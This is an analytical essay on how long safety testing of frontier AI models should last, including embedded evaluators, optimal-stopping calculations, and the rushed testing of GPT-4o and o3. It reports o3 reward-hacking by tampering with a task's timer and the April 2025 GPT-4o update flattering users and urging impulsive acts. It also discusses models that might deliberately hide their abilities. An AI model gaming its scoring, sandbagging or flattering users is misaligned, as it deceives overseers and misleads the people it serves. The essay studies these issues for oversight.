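In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most capable AI models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

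OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations the company chose: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will begin with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is ready for release. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

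The published terms give none of these evaluators the power to block a release or extend a test. Each is like a fourth person in the experiment who can see the screen but has no button to press, though they can still influence the people who do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes over access or redactions there. If the findings alarmed the committee, the board could act on them.

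OpenAI also keeps considerable control over what Transluce can see and publish. It approves the participating staff and decides any request for further access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, allow confidential information to be redacted, but don't allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

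Such limits matter because outsiders are useful mainly for judgements that don't repeat the company's mistakes. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* similarly describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes checks of how a developer ran its own tests from assessments that use independent methods. Checking the developer's tests can catch a hasty conclusion but may miss a danger the tests were never designed to find. Transluce's pilot will mostly check OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, though Transluce can also run some of its own.

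Talking to staff is another way to find what the official tests missed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

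An outside judgement can also come too late to affect how long testing lasts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published this disagreement on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. On the same day, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but outsiders could not check most of the evidence behind them.

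## How long testing should last in a worked release decision

The best length for a real model's tests depends on figures that are hard to get, so the case that follows is invented.

A company has trained a new model that has a 10 percent chance of being able to carry out serious cyberattacks. If the model has this ability, each week of testing has a 30 percent chance of revealing it. Releasing the model with the ability undetected leads to a loss, *L*. If the tests reveal the ability, the company adds safeguards and avoids the whole loss. Each week of delay costs *c*, and the tests never raise a false alarm.

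After *n* weeks in which the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is

0.1 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.9)

The numerator is the chance that the model has the ability and *n* weeks of tests have missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the 90 percent prior chance that the model lacks the ability. Another week of testing prevents an average loss of this fraction × 0.3 × *L*, so it is worth doing while that product exceeds *c*.

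Suppose the loss is 100*c*, where *c* is the cost of a week's delay. After three clean weeks the chance is 3.7 percent, and a fourth week would prevent an average loss of 1.1*c*. A fifth would prevent only 0.8*c*, so the company should stop after four. Each clean week lowers the chance further, so no later week is worth its cost either. If the loss is below about 33*c*, even the first week is not worth its cost.

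*AdaStop* (2026) proposes the same rule for testing neural networks, which is to stop when the estimated chance of finding another fault falls below the cost of a check divided by the value of finding a fault. It also describes more cautious versions, such as running a set number of further checks after that point.

Now suppose that before each week's tests the team has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it already knows enough. If there is nothing to find, the results are:

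| Loss | Best length | Chance of the ability after that | Team completes the full period | Average weeks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100*c* | 4 weeks | 2.6% | 81% | 0.5 |
| 1,000*c* | 10 weeks | 0.3% | 60% | 2.4 |
| 10,000*c* | 17 weeks | 0.03% | 42% | 5.9 |

This is the information-stopping account's prediction in numbers: the same error rate leads to a larger shortfall when more is at stake.

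With a loss of 10,000*c*, the mistakes raise the chance of releasing the model with an undetected ability from 0.02 percent to 1.5 percent. About 70 percent of that risk comes from tests that end after two weeks or less.

Fechner errors, which are rare when one choice is clearly better, would do much less damage. The first week of testing costs *c* and prevents an average loss of 300*c*, so a team is unlikely to skip it by mistake. After 14 clean weeks, the next week prevents an average loss of only 2.3*c*, and the team might easily stop. But the net loss from stopping after 14 weeks instead of 17 is less than 2*c*. Such errors could shorten a major test by weeks without adding much danger.

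### Evidence that points only one way

In the urn game, a lead could grow or disappear as new balls arrived. In the release case, the chance of danger falls in the same way every time unless the team finds a danger, which ends the search. The team can therefore work out on the first day that it should stop after, say, ten clean weeks.

In Reshidi and colleagues' experiment, where strong evidence could come early or late, fixing the length of the search in advance led people to search for too long. In the release case, fixing the length of testing in advance loses nothing, as long as testing still ends when testers find a problem. A manager who wants to stop after six weeks without finding one would have to explain which of the original figures was wrong.

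Tests that can reveal an ability but never rule it out give a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, turn this into a formula. They order tests by the severity of the danger each can detect, and assume that a model always fails tests above its true level. Their estimate is the most severe danger that any test reveals, so it can never exceed the true level.

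The chance that the tests miss a dangerous model depends on how far the model is past the danger threshold and how sensitive the tests are over that range. If the tests are equally sensitive throughout and catch half of the models one unit past the threshold, they catch 75 percent of those two units past it but only 29 percent of those half a unit past it. They are therefore most likely to miss a model that has only just become dangerous, and a 30 percent chance of detecting such a model each week may be too optimistic.

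### A lab that bears a tenth of the loss

The calculation so far treats the company and everyone else as one decision-maker who receives both sides' gains and losses. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) also use what such a decision-maker would do as the ideal for judging research done to win approval.

A company doesn't receive all the benefits of testing. Suppose a missed ability would cause a loss of 1,000*c*, and the lab would bear only a tenth of that loss but the whole cost of delay. The lab's own loss would be 100*c*, so for its own interests it should stop after four weeks instead of ten. Judged before testing starts, the six weeks it skips would cost 5.5*c* in delay and prevent an average loss of 21*c*, but only 2.1*c* of that loss would fall on the lab. The lab has made no error of judgement, so asking its staff to think again would not change their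 answer.

The pattern across releases also differs. This lab would test its three releases for 0, 4 and 10 weeks, when 4, 10 and 17 weeks would be best for everyone. The information-stopping account does not predict that a lab would fall well short on all three or skip the shortest test altogether. A lab that tests its minor releases too little, as well as its major ones, therefore looks more like one with the wrong incentives than one that misjudges when to stop.

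*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies a more extreme case, in which a firm earns the same profit whether its product is good or harmful, and pays for none of the harm. Without regulation, the firm puts the product on sale at once and never withdraws it.

If the lab had to pay for the whole loss, and had enough money to do so, it would go back to testing for ten weeks. But Henry and colleagues find that full liability is ideal only when the firm also collects all the benefit of a good product. If the public receives much of the benefit, full liability can discourage firms from developing and testing useful products at all.

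Delay also has a cost to the public, who have to wait for a useful model. If the lab bore a tenth of the loss and a tenth of the cost of delay, it would stop after ten weeks without any regulation, because only the ratio of the two matters. Whether a real lab's incentives are too weak therefore depends on what share of each it bears. A lab racing a rival to market may bear most of the cost of delay.

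### Abilities the testers cannot reach

In the urn game, drawing enough balls would always reveal the answer, but testing may never reveal whether a model is dangerous. If the testers' methods cannot detect a third of models' dangerous abilities, the chance that the model is dangerous never falls below 3.6 percent, however long testing continues without finding a problem.

The best testing lengths each fall by a week, to 3, 9 and 16 weeks, because there is less to find each week. But with a loss of 10,000*c*, a model released after the best length of testing is now about 140 times as likely to be dangerous as when the methods could detect any danger. More weeks of the same tests would barely help, but safeguards that prevented the whole loss would be worth as much as 360 weeks of delay.

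The figure of a third is invented, but testers' methods do miss abilities. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tried to bring out abilities that had been deliberately hidden in models. Better prompts revealed them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning (further training) did. This shows that a common method can fail completely, but not how often it would fail on a model that wasn't designed to hide anything.

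AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which better elicitation improved results as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. A company that elicits poorly may in effect be testing a much weaker model than the one it will release.

The choice of scaffold, the software that organises a model's steps and gives it tools, can greatly affect a model's test score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried three scaffolds with five models on tasks such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain some of the gap. Starace had predicted that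 scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this.

Other comparisons have found little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two scaffolds built for particular companies' models with METR's own general-purpose ones. The specialised scaffolds did not do significantly better with either model tested. A testing team with a good basic setup may gain little by improving it, but the team can't know this without trying.

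### Repeated tests and longer attempts

The invented case also assumes that each week of testing has a 30 percent chance of a find, regardless of earlier results. Real tests are not independent. If the model failed last week because the task was too hard in the time allowed, it will probably fail again this week under the same conditions.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how this affects repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it fails all *k* tries is (1 – *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Averaged over many problems, the failure rate can shrink much more slowly, because the model soon solves the easy problems and leaves those with a tiny *p*. They found both patterns in data on mathematics problems and on attempts to make models answer harmful requests.

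To apply the same reasoning to the invented case, suppose the weekly chance of finding a real ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 percent. The average is still 30 percent, but ten weeks of tests would miss 15 percent of real abilities instead of 3 percent. The best testing lengths change from 4, 10 and 17 weeks to 3, 13 and 42. A team with a 5 percent weekly chance of stopping by mistake would complete the 42 weeks only 12 percent of the time, so the information-stopping account matters more if some abilities are much harder to find than others.

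Some behaviour is too rare for any practical test to catch. If a model does something harmful once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has a 1 percent chance of detecting it, while a billion requests from users will produce about a thousand cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates such risks by measuring how likely the behaviour is on each test request and extrapolating to a larger number of requests. This works only if the test requests resemble what users will ask.

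A team can let the model work longer on each attempt instead of repeating a test. Testers usually limit this with a budget of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing becomes expensive because teams run many tasks several times each.

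The token budget can greatly affect the final verdict. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens, leading models could reliably complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to 14 hours. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. A team could have repeated that test at 10 million tokens for months and learned almost nothing more.

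How much a bigger budget helps depends on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared commonly used budgets with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
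| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so their scores are only a lower bound on what the models can do.

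AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by seeing whether an attack succeeds. If so, a bigger budget may reveal less about abilities that are hard to check on a computer. Even on computer tasks, a bigger budget does not always help. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens for its software tasks, and the result barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a larger budget hardly helped one model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. But its experiments used budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, so they could not have revealed the kind of success AISI saw only above 10 million.

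AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) also warns that thorough evaluations are getting longer while rapid release cycles leave less time for them. The institute's solution is a program that stops repeating a test question once the estimated score is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) reports that the program removed between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials and reached equivalent conclusions. The program is slower to stop when the score is close to zero, which matters for dangerous abilities because a model that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of 14 percent.

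Such a program can free up time for longer attempts or better elicitation. It can't show whether the team needs them, because a score can be very precise and still far below what the model could do with a bigger budget.

### Stopping early because the odds are unknown

The company in the invented case knows that the chance of danger is 10 percent, but for a new kind of AI model, any such figure is a guess. In Auster and colleagues' framework, planning for the worst case means considering a range of figures and judging each plan by the one that makes it look worst. Decisive evidence in their framework exists only if one of two possibilities is true, as when a theorist looks for a proof of a theorem that may be false.

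Suppose the company thinks the chance of danger could be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, and the loss is 1,000*c*. If it were sure the chance was 1 percent, it would test for 4 weeks, and if it were sure the chance was 50 percent, it would test for 16. After several clean weeks, it worries most that the dangerous ability was likely all along and the tests missed it by chance, so it tests for the full 16 weeks. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent would consider the last six weeks wasted.

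Early in the search, the greatest fear may instead be that there is nothing to find and the testing will drag on for months. A person who knows they will be unable to stop later has a reason to stop now. If they were certain to stop later, the worst case would again be that the danger is real. When the range is wide enough, they hedge by stopping at random. A theorist who knows how obsessive they can become may give up after a few failed attempts, while one who doesn't foresee this will search for too long.

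Auster and colleagues give a formula for complete ignorance, where the chance could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. To apply it to the invented case, we must also assume that finding a real danger is as much of a success as releasing a safe model, and that permanently withholding a safe model would cost 200*c*. The chance of stopping in any week is then about √(0.36*c*/*L*), where 0.36 is the continuous rate that gives a 30 percent chance of detection each week. With a loss *L* of 1,000*c*, this is 1.9 percent a week, so a search that found nothing would last about a year on average.

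The next table compares this with random mistakes. It gives the chance that a test with nothing to find ends sooner than would be best if the chance of danger were known to be 10 percent.

| Loss | Best length | Ends early through 5% weekly mistakes | Ends early through complete ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100*c* | 4 weeks | 19% | 21% |
| 1,000*c* | 10 weeks | 40% | 17% |
| 10,000*c* | 17 weeks | 58% | 10% |

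When the stakes are higher, random mistakes end more tests early, but a company that knows nothing about the odds ends fewer early. Aversion to unknown odds could therefore explain hasty testing before major releases only if the odds are also less certain for those releases. This is plausible, since a flagship model is more likely than a small update to do things no earlier model could.

The early stopping also depends on how the company regards a discovered danger. A safety team may see the discovery as a success. But a company that wants to sell the model may be worse off if the model has a dangerous ability, whether or not the tests reveal it. Auster and colleagues point out that when one possibility is worse whatever the person does, their theory predicts no unusual behavior, and the person acts as if the most pessimistic figure were correct. In the earlier example, such a company would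 test for 16 weeks and never stop too soon.

*Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) finds a similar pattern using a different theory of unknown odds. As the odds become less certain, a person gathers more information, until the odds are so uncertain that they gather none and take a bet with known odds instead. A developer might likewise skip a long investigation and apply its strongest safeguards at once because it has so little idea what the tests would find.

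## GPT-4o and o3, tested before a fixed launch date

The company in the worked example could keep testing for as long as another week was worth the delay. OpenAI's testers did not have that choice with GPT-4o, which the company launched in May 2024 to power ChatGPT. In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush their tests to meet it.

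### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Before the tests began, the company invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," said one of three people who spoke to the Post.

A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave a more favourable account. Because the team knew time would be tight, it began rehearsing the tests a few weeks before the launch. It also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars booking human evaluators in different cities, so that everyone could start as soon as the model was ready, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. The tests took one week. The team member thought this was enough time to complete them, but called the timing "squeezed" and said nobody wanted to do it again.

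OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders. It had also held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and promised to allow more time in future.

Because of the rehearsals, more work went into the tests than the one week suggests. But a team can't rehearse its response to a surprise. If GPT-4o had done unexpectedly well on a biology test, the testers would have needed time to find out why and try harder versions, and the advisers would have needed time to decide what the result meant.

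Outsiders had to wait longer to judge the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, about three months after the launch. Under the rules it describes, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was medium or lower.

The launch date ended these tests. Before seeing any results, the team knew roughly how long it had to test, and nobody looked at the evidence and concluded that it was enough. The information-stopping account, as stated, does not apply to GPT-4o because it assumes that a lab stops when it judges that no further test is worth running.

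Random mistakes would also rarely produce a test this short. In the worked example where ten weeks of testing is best, a team with a 5 percent weekly chance of stopping by mistake stops after a week or less about 10 percent of the time. A launch date one week after the model arrives always limits testing to a week or less.

GPT-4o may not have been the first model OpenAI rushed. William Saunders, a research engineer who left the company in February 2024, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before GPT-4o's final tests, so he was presumably describing earlier products.

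### What the fallback plan changed

OpenAI had fixed the launch date, but testing could still change which version of GPT-4o the public received. In April, the company's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This plan depended on a week of testing being long enough to find a problem.

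The same plan weakened the case for stopping after a week. OpenAI could have launched the earlier version on the promised date and kept testing the newer one. Each further week of testing would then have meant giving up only the difference in value between the two versions. If that difference is a tenth of what OpenAI would give up by having nothing to launch, the best length of testing in the worked example with a loss of 1,000*c* rises from 10 weeks to 17.

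Whether a week was too short also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous, and the Post reported that employees expected it to pass. If the chance of a dangerous ability is 1 percent rather than 10, and the loss from missing it is 400*c*, the first week of tests prevents an average loss of 1.2*c* and the second only 0.84*c*, so one week is best. With a loss of 1,000*c*, four weeks would be best. The length of the tests therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI tested too little, but if a week was the right amount, this was partly luck, because the launch calendar set the length.

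### Days for o3, months for GPT-4

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) presents it as one of a series of models trained to think for longer before responding. A few days before the release, the Financial Times reported that the company was cutting its testing short. The newspaper's sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, and that one current tester thought the company should be getting more cautious instead.

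The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months of testing, while o3 had days. According to Windows Central, a person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing.

The difference in testing time is probably smaller than the comparison of six months with a few days suggests. When GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning for safety and ease of use, so OpenAI spent part of that time changing the model rather than measuring what it could do. The six months also covered the whole project, while the "days" were how long some testers had with o3, and others had longer.

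The discovery after two months is harder to dismiss. Suppose testers have an even chance of finding an ability within eight weeks, and the chance is the same each day. They would find it about 6 percent of the time in five days of testing, and about 17 percent of the time in 15 days. But these figures hold only if testers start from nothing with each model. Once they have found an ability in GPT-4, they know to look for it in o3 and may already have a suitable test.

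The reason o3's testing ended is less clear. The Decoder reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. That explains the hurry, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI fixed the date before seeing results, as it did with GPT-4o. Its leaders may have looked at the early results and decided that more testing was not worth falling behind a rival. In that case they did judge that enough was known, and the account could apply. But their judgment may also have been correct from the company's point of view, like that of the lab in the worked example that bears most of the harm from delay and little of the loss.

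### METR's 15 days

METR was one of several outside groups that tested o3 before its release. According to the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, METR's work spanned 15 days and used earlier checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. OpenAI shared some of its test results to help METR interpret what it found. The US and British government institutes, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs also had early access.

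METR estimated that o3 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. o3 did better than any public model METR had tested and exceeded METR's projections. METR also found that in about 1 percent of all attempts, o3 tried to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer.

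The cheating was common in that task and rare elsewhere. If o3 had cheated at a uniform rate of 1 percent, there would have been a 79 percent chance of seeing no cheating in 24 attempts. At the rate METR saw in the speed task, that chance would be less than 1 percent. With only 15 days to test, the choice of tasks therefore matters a great deal, and repeating the wrong ones for another month might have added little.

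METR did not think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. However, it had tested the model quickly and with only simple scaffolds, and a model that deliberately hid its abilities might not have shown signs of this in anything METR could read. METR had been similarly cautious about o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, and could not confidently put an upper limit on that model's capabilities.

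A news story about the evaluation, which All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* rewords, carries a clarification dated 27 April that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time with o3 than with o1. Some readers had taken METR's remark about working quickly to mean that OpenAI had given it less time than before. METR's experience therefore supports the claim that the testing was short, but not that it was getting shorter.

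METR also lacked more than time. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's report, outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model, however well they test it. METR suggested also testing models during development and checking whether a model was underperforming on purpose, and a later launch date would not have provided either.

Later that year, METR got more of the information it wanted from OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls its evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward", partly because OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such answers can save an evaluator weeks of inferring the same things from the model's behaviour, but the evaluator has to trust them.

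### OpenAI's case for faster tests

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, in part by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

This argument is reasonable within limits. If a program can ask a model a thousand questions overnight and grade the answers, a test that once kept experts busy for weeks may take hours. The number of days is then a poor measure of the evidence gathered. Likewise, in the urn game, someone who draws 19 balls in a minute knows as much as someone who draws them in an hour.

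Automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to measure. Building a new test still takes time, and so does understanding an odd result. In o3's speed task, a program that recorded only the score would have registered five very fast solutions. A person or another program had to examine how the model achieved them. METR has since automated part of that work. When it evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating.

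Tests have also become slower because some now have models work as agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A question-and-answer test takes moments, but an agent may need many hours for one attempt at a long task. OpenAI has not published how many attempts, tasks and hours of expert work went into testing GPT-4 and o3. Those figures would make its argument easier to assess, because they would show whether o3 was tested less or got the same amount of testing in a shorter time.

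### If the mistake was in the date

A defender of the information-stopping account could reply that OpenAI's leaders did judge how much testing GPT-4o would need when they chose its launch date, but may have guessed too low.

That is possible, but a launch date, like Anthropic's three-month interval, is a single forecast, and the account gives no reason to expect a worse forecast for a major release. The group experiment also doesn't suggest that planning ahead leads to haste, since participants who had to set the length of a search in advance made it too long. But they only had to consider the prize and the cost of waiting, while a company also thinks about its customers and competitors.

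Fixed dates can nevertheless produce the pattern that the account predicts. Suppose that a company allows two weeks for testing before every launch, whatever the model. A minor update that needs one week gets one too many. The larger releases in the worked example fall short:

| Weeks of testing needed | Weeks short with a two-week slot | Average weeks short through 5% weekly mistakes |
|---|---|---|
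| 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 17 | 15 | 5.9 |

Both columns grow as more testing is needed, and the fixed slot also produces too much testing of minor releases. An outsider who knew only that a company under-tested its big models and over-tested its small ones could not tell whether fixed slots or random mistakes were the cause. The spread of testing times would be a better clue, because fixed slots make all tests last about the same time, while random mistakes make their lengths vary widely, as they did in the urn experiment.

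A stronger version of the reply is that leaders can postpone a launch at any time, so each day they keep to the date, they decide again that the tests will be sufficient. This restores the repeated judgements that the account needs. But as with OpenAI's board, testing ends if nobody acts, and people may not act because they don't want to be the one to disappoint everybody. Nearly all of these errors shorten the search, whereas random mistakes could also lengthen it.

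A second opinion on the evidence can't help a team that has run out of time. The company has to set the launch date after it sees the test results, or agree beforehand on what would change it. Laws could also set a minimum testing time. Leaders can change schedules when they want to. In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and monitoring, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

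### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Nobody has measured whether AI models tested against a deadline are more dangerous. The closest measured parallel is drug approval. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. By 2008, the target was to decide on 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months.

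Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn counted how many drugs approved under these deadlines later had a severe safety problem (*New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008). A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. The figures first published were 14 percent for drugs approved shortly before their deadline and 3 percent for the others.

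The FDA objected that the study contained errors. Daniel Carpenter conceded that he and his colleagues had missed four or five of the warnings, but replied that the agency's own records were also missing many, and he released his data. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved close to the deadline later had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others.

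The correction reduced the ratio to three, from nearly five. The remaining difference is based on few cases, about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. By a standard calculation, the true gap could be anywhere between about 2 and 18 percentage points.

One explanation is that reviewers hurry. Another is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers approve the straightforward ones early, more of the doubtful ones will be left near the deadline, and these will cause more trouble later even if nobody rushes. The raw comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

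The parallel with GPT-4o is closest at the last stage. A drug company has normally finished its main trials by the time it applies for approval, so the deadline limits how long FDA officials can spend studying the evidence. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was in a similar position when the preparedness team warned it to expect little time with the results. But OpenAI set the deadline for its own product, whereas the FDA does not sell the drugs it reviews and can refuse to approve one when the deadline arrives.

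### Access in 2026, and what companies do with the results

Some outside evaluators no longer work to the deadline of a single launch. Apollo got four months inside OpenAI, and METR's staff at Anthropic have continuing access. These teams study a company's models and practices in general, so their time is not directly comparable with the 15 days METR had to test o3 before its release. Pre-launch testing times are hard to find for particular models launched in 2026.

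More testing time does not guarantee more independence. METR disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that leading companies have fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lack genuinely independent audits and do not make clear who has the authority to decide.

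A long, independent test is worth little if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies act on outside findings. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classified 179 of them as pointing to a significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

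Governments did little more. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings whose effect on public policy the researchers could trace, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent may include warnings that companies acted on, because the study counted a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that quietly fixed a problem before launch would count as having done nothing. The study also covers evaluations of all kinds, many published after the model was in use, when a launch date no longer mattered.

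Still, the less likely a company is to act on what its tests find, the shorter the testing should be. In the worked example, the company always adds safeguards when the tests reveal a danger. If it did so only 14 percent of the time, the share of significant findings with a documented response, each discovery would prevent much less harm on average. With a loss of 1,000*c*, the best length of testing would fall from ten weeks to five. The true response rate is probably higher than 14 percent, since some responses are private, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

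## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

The information-stopping account also predicts that companies test minor releases for longer than they need to. In April 2025, almost a year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI instead tested an update to the model too little. It treated the update as routine, released it despite some testers' doubts, and began withdrawing it three days after it had reached all users.

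The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. The Preparedness Framework does not track sycophancy, so the case shows how OpenAI decided it had tested enough but not how well it tests for dangerous capabilities.

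### Good scores and a vague unease

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each combined many small training changes that the company had first tested separately. One of the April changes rewarded the model partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the April changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

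OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Experts also talked to the model. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also discourages it.

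OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold the update because of the experts' impressions alone. It released the update because users had liked the model, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

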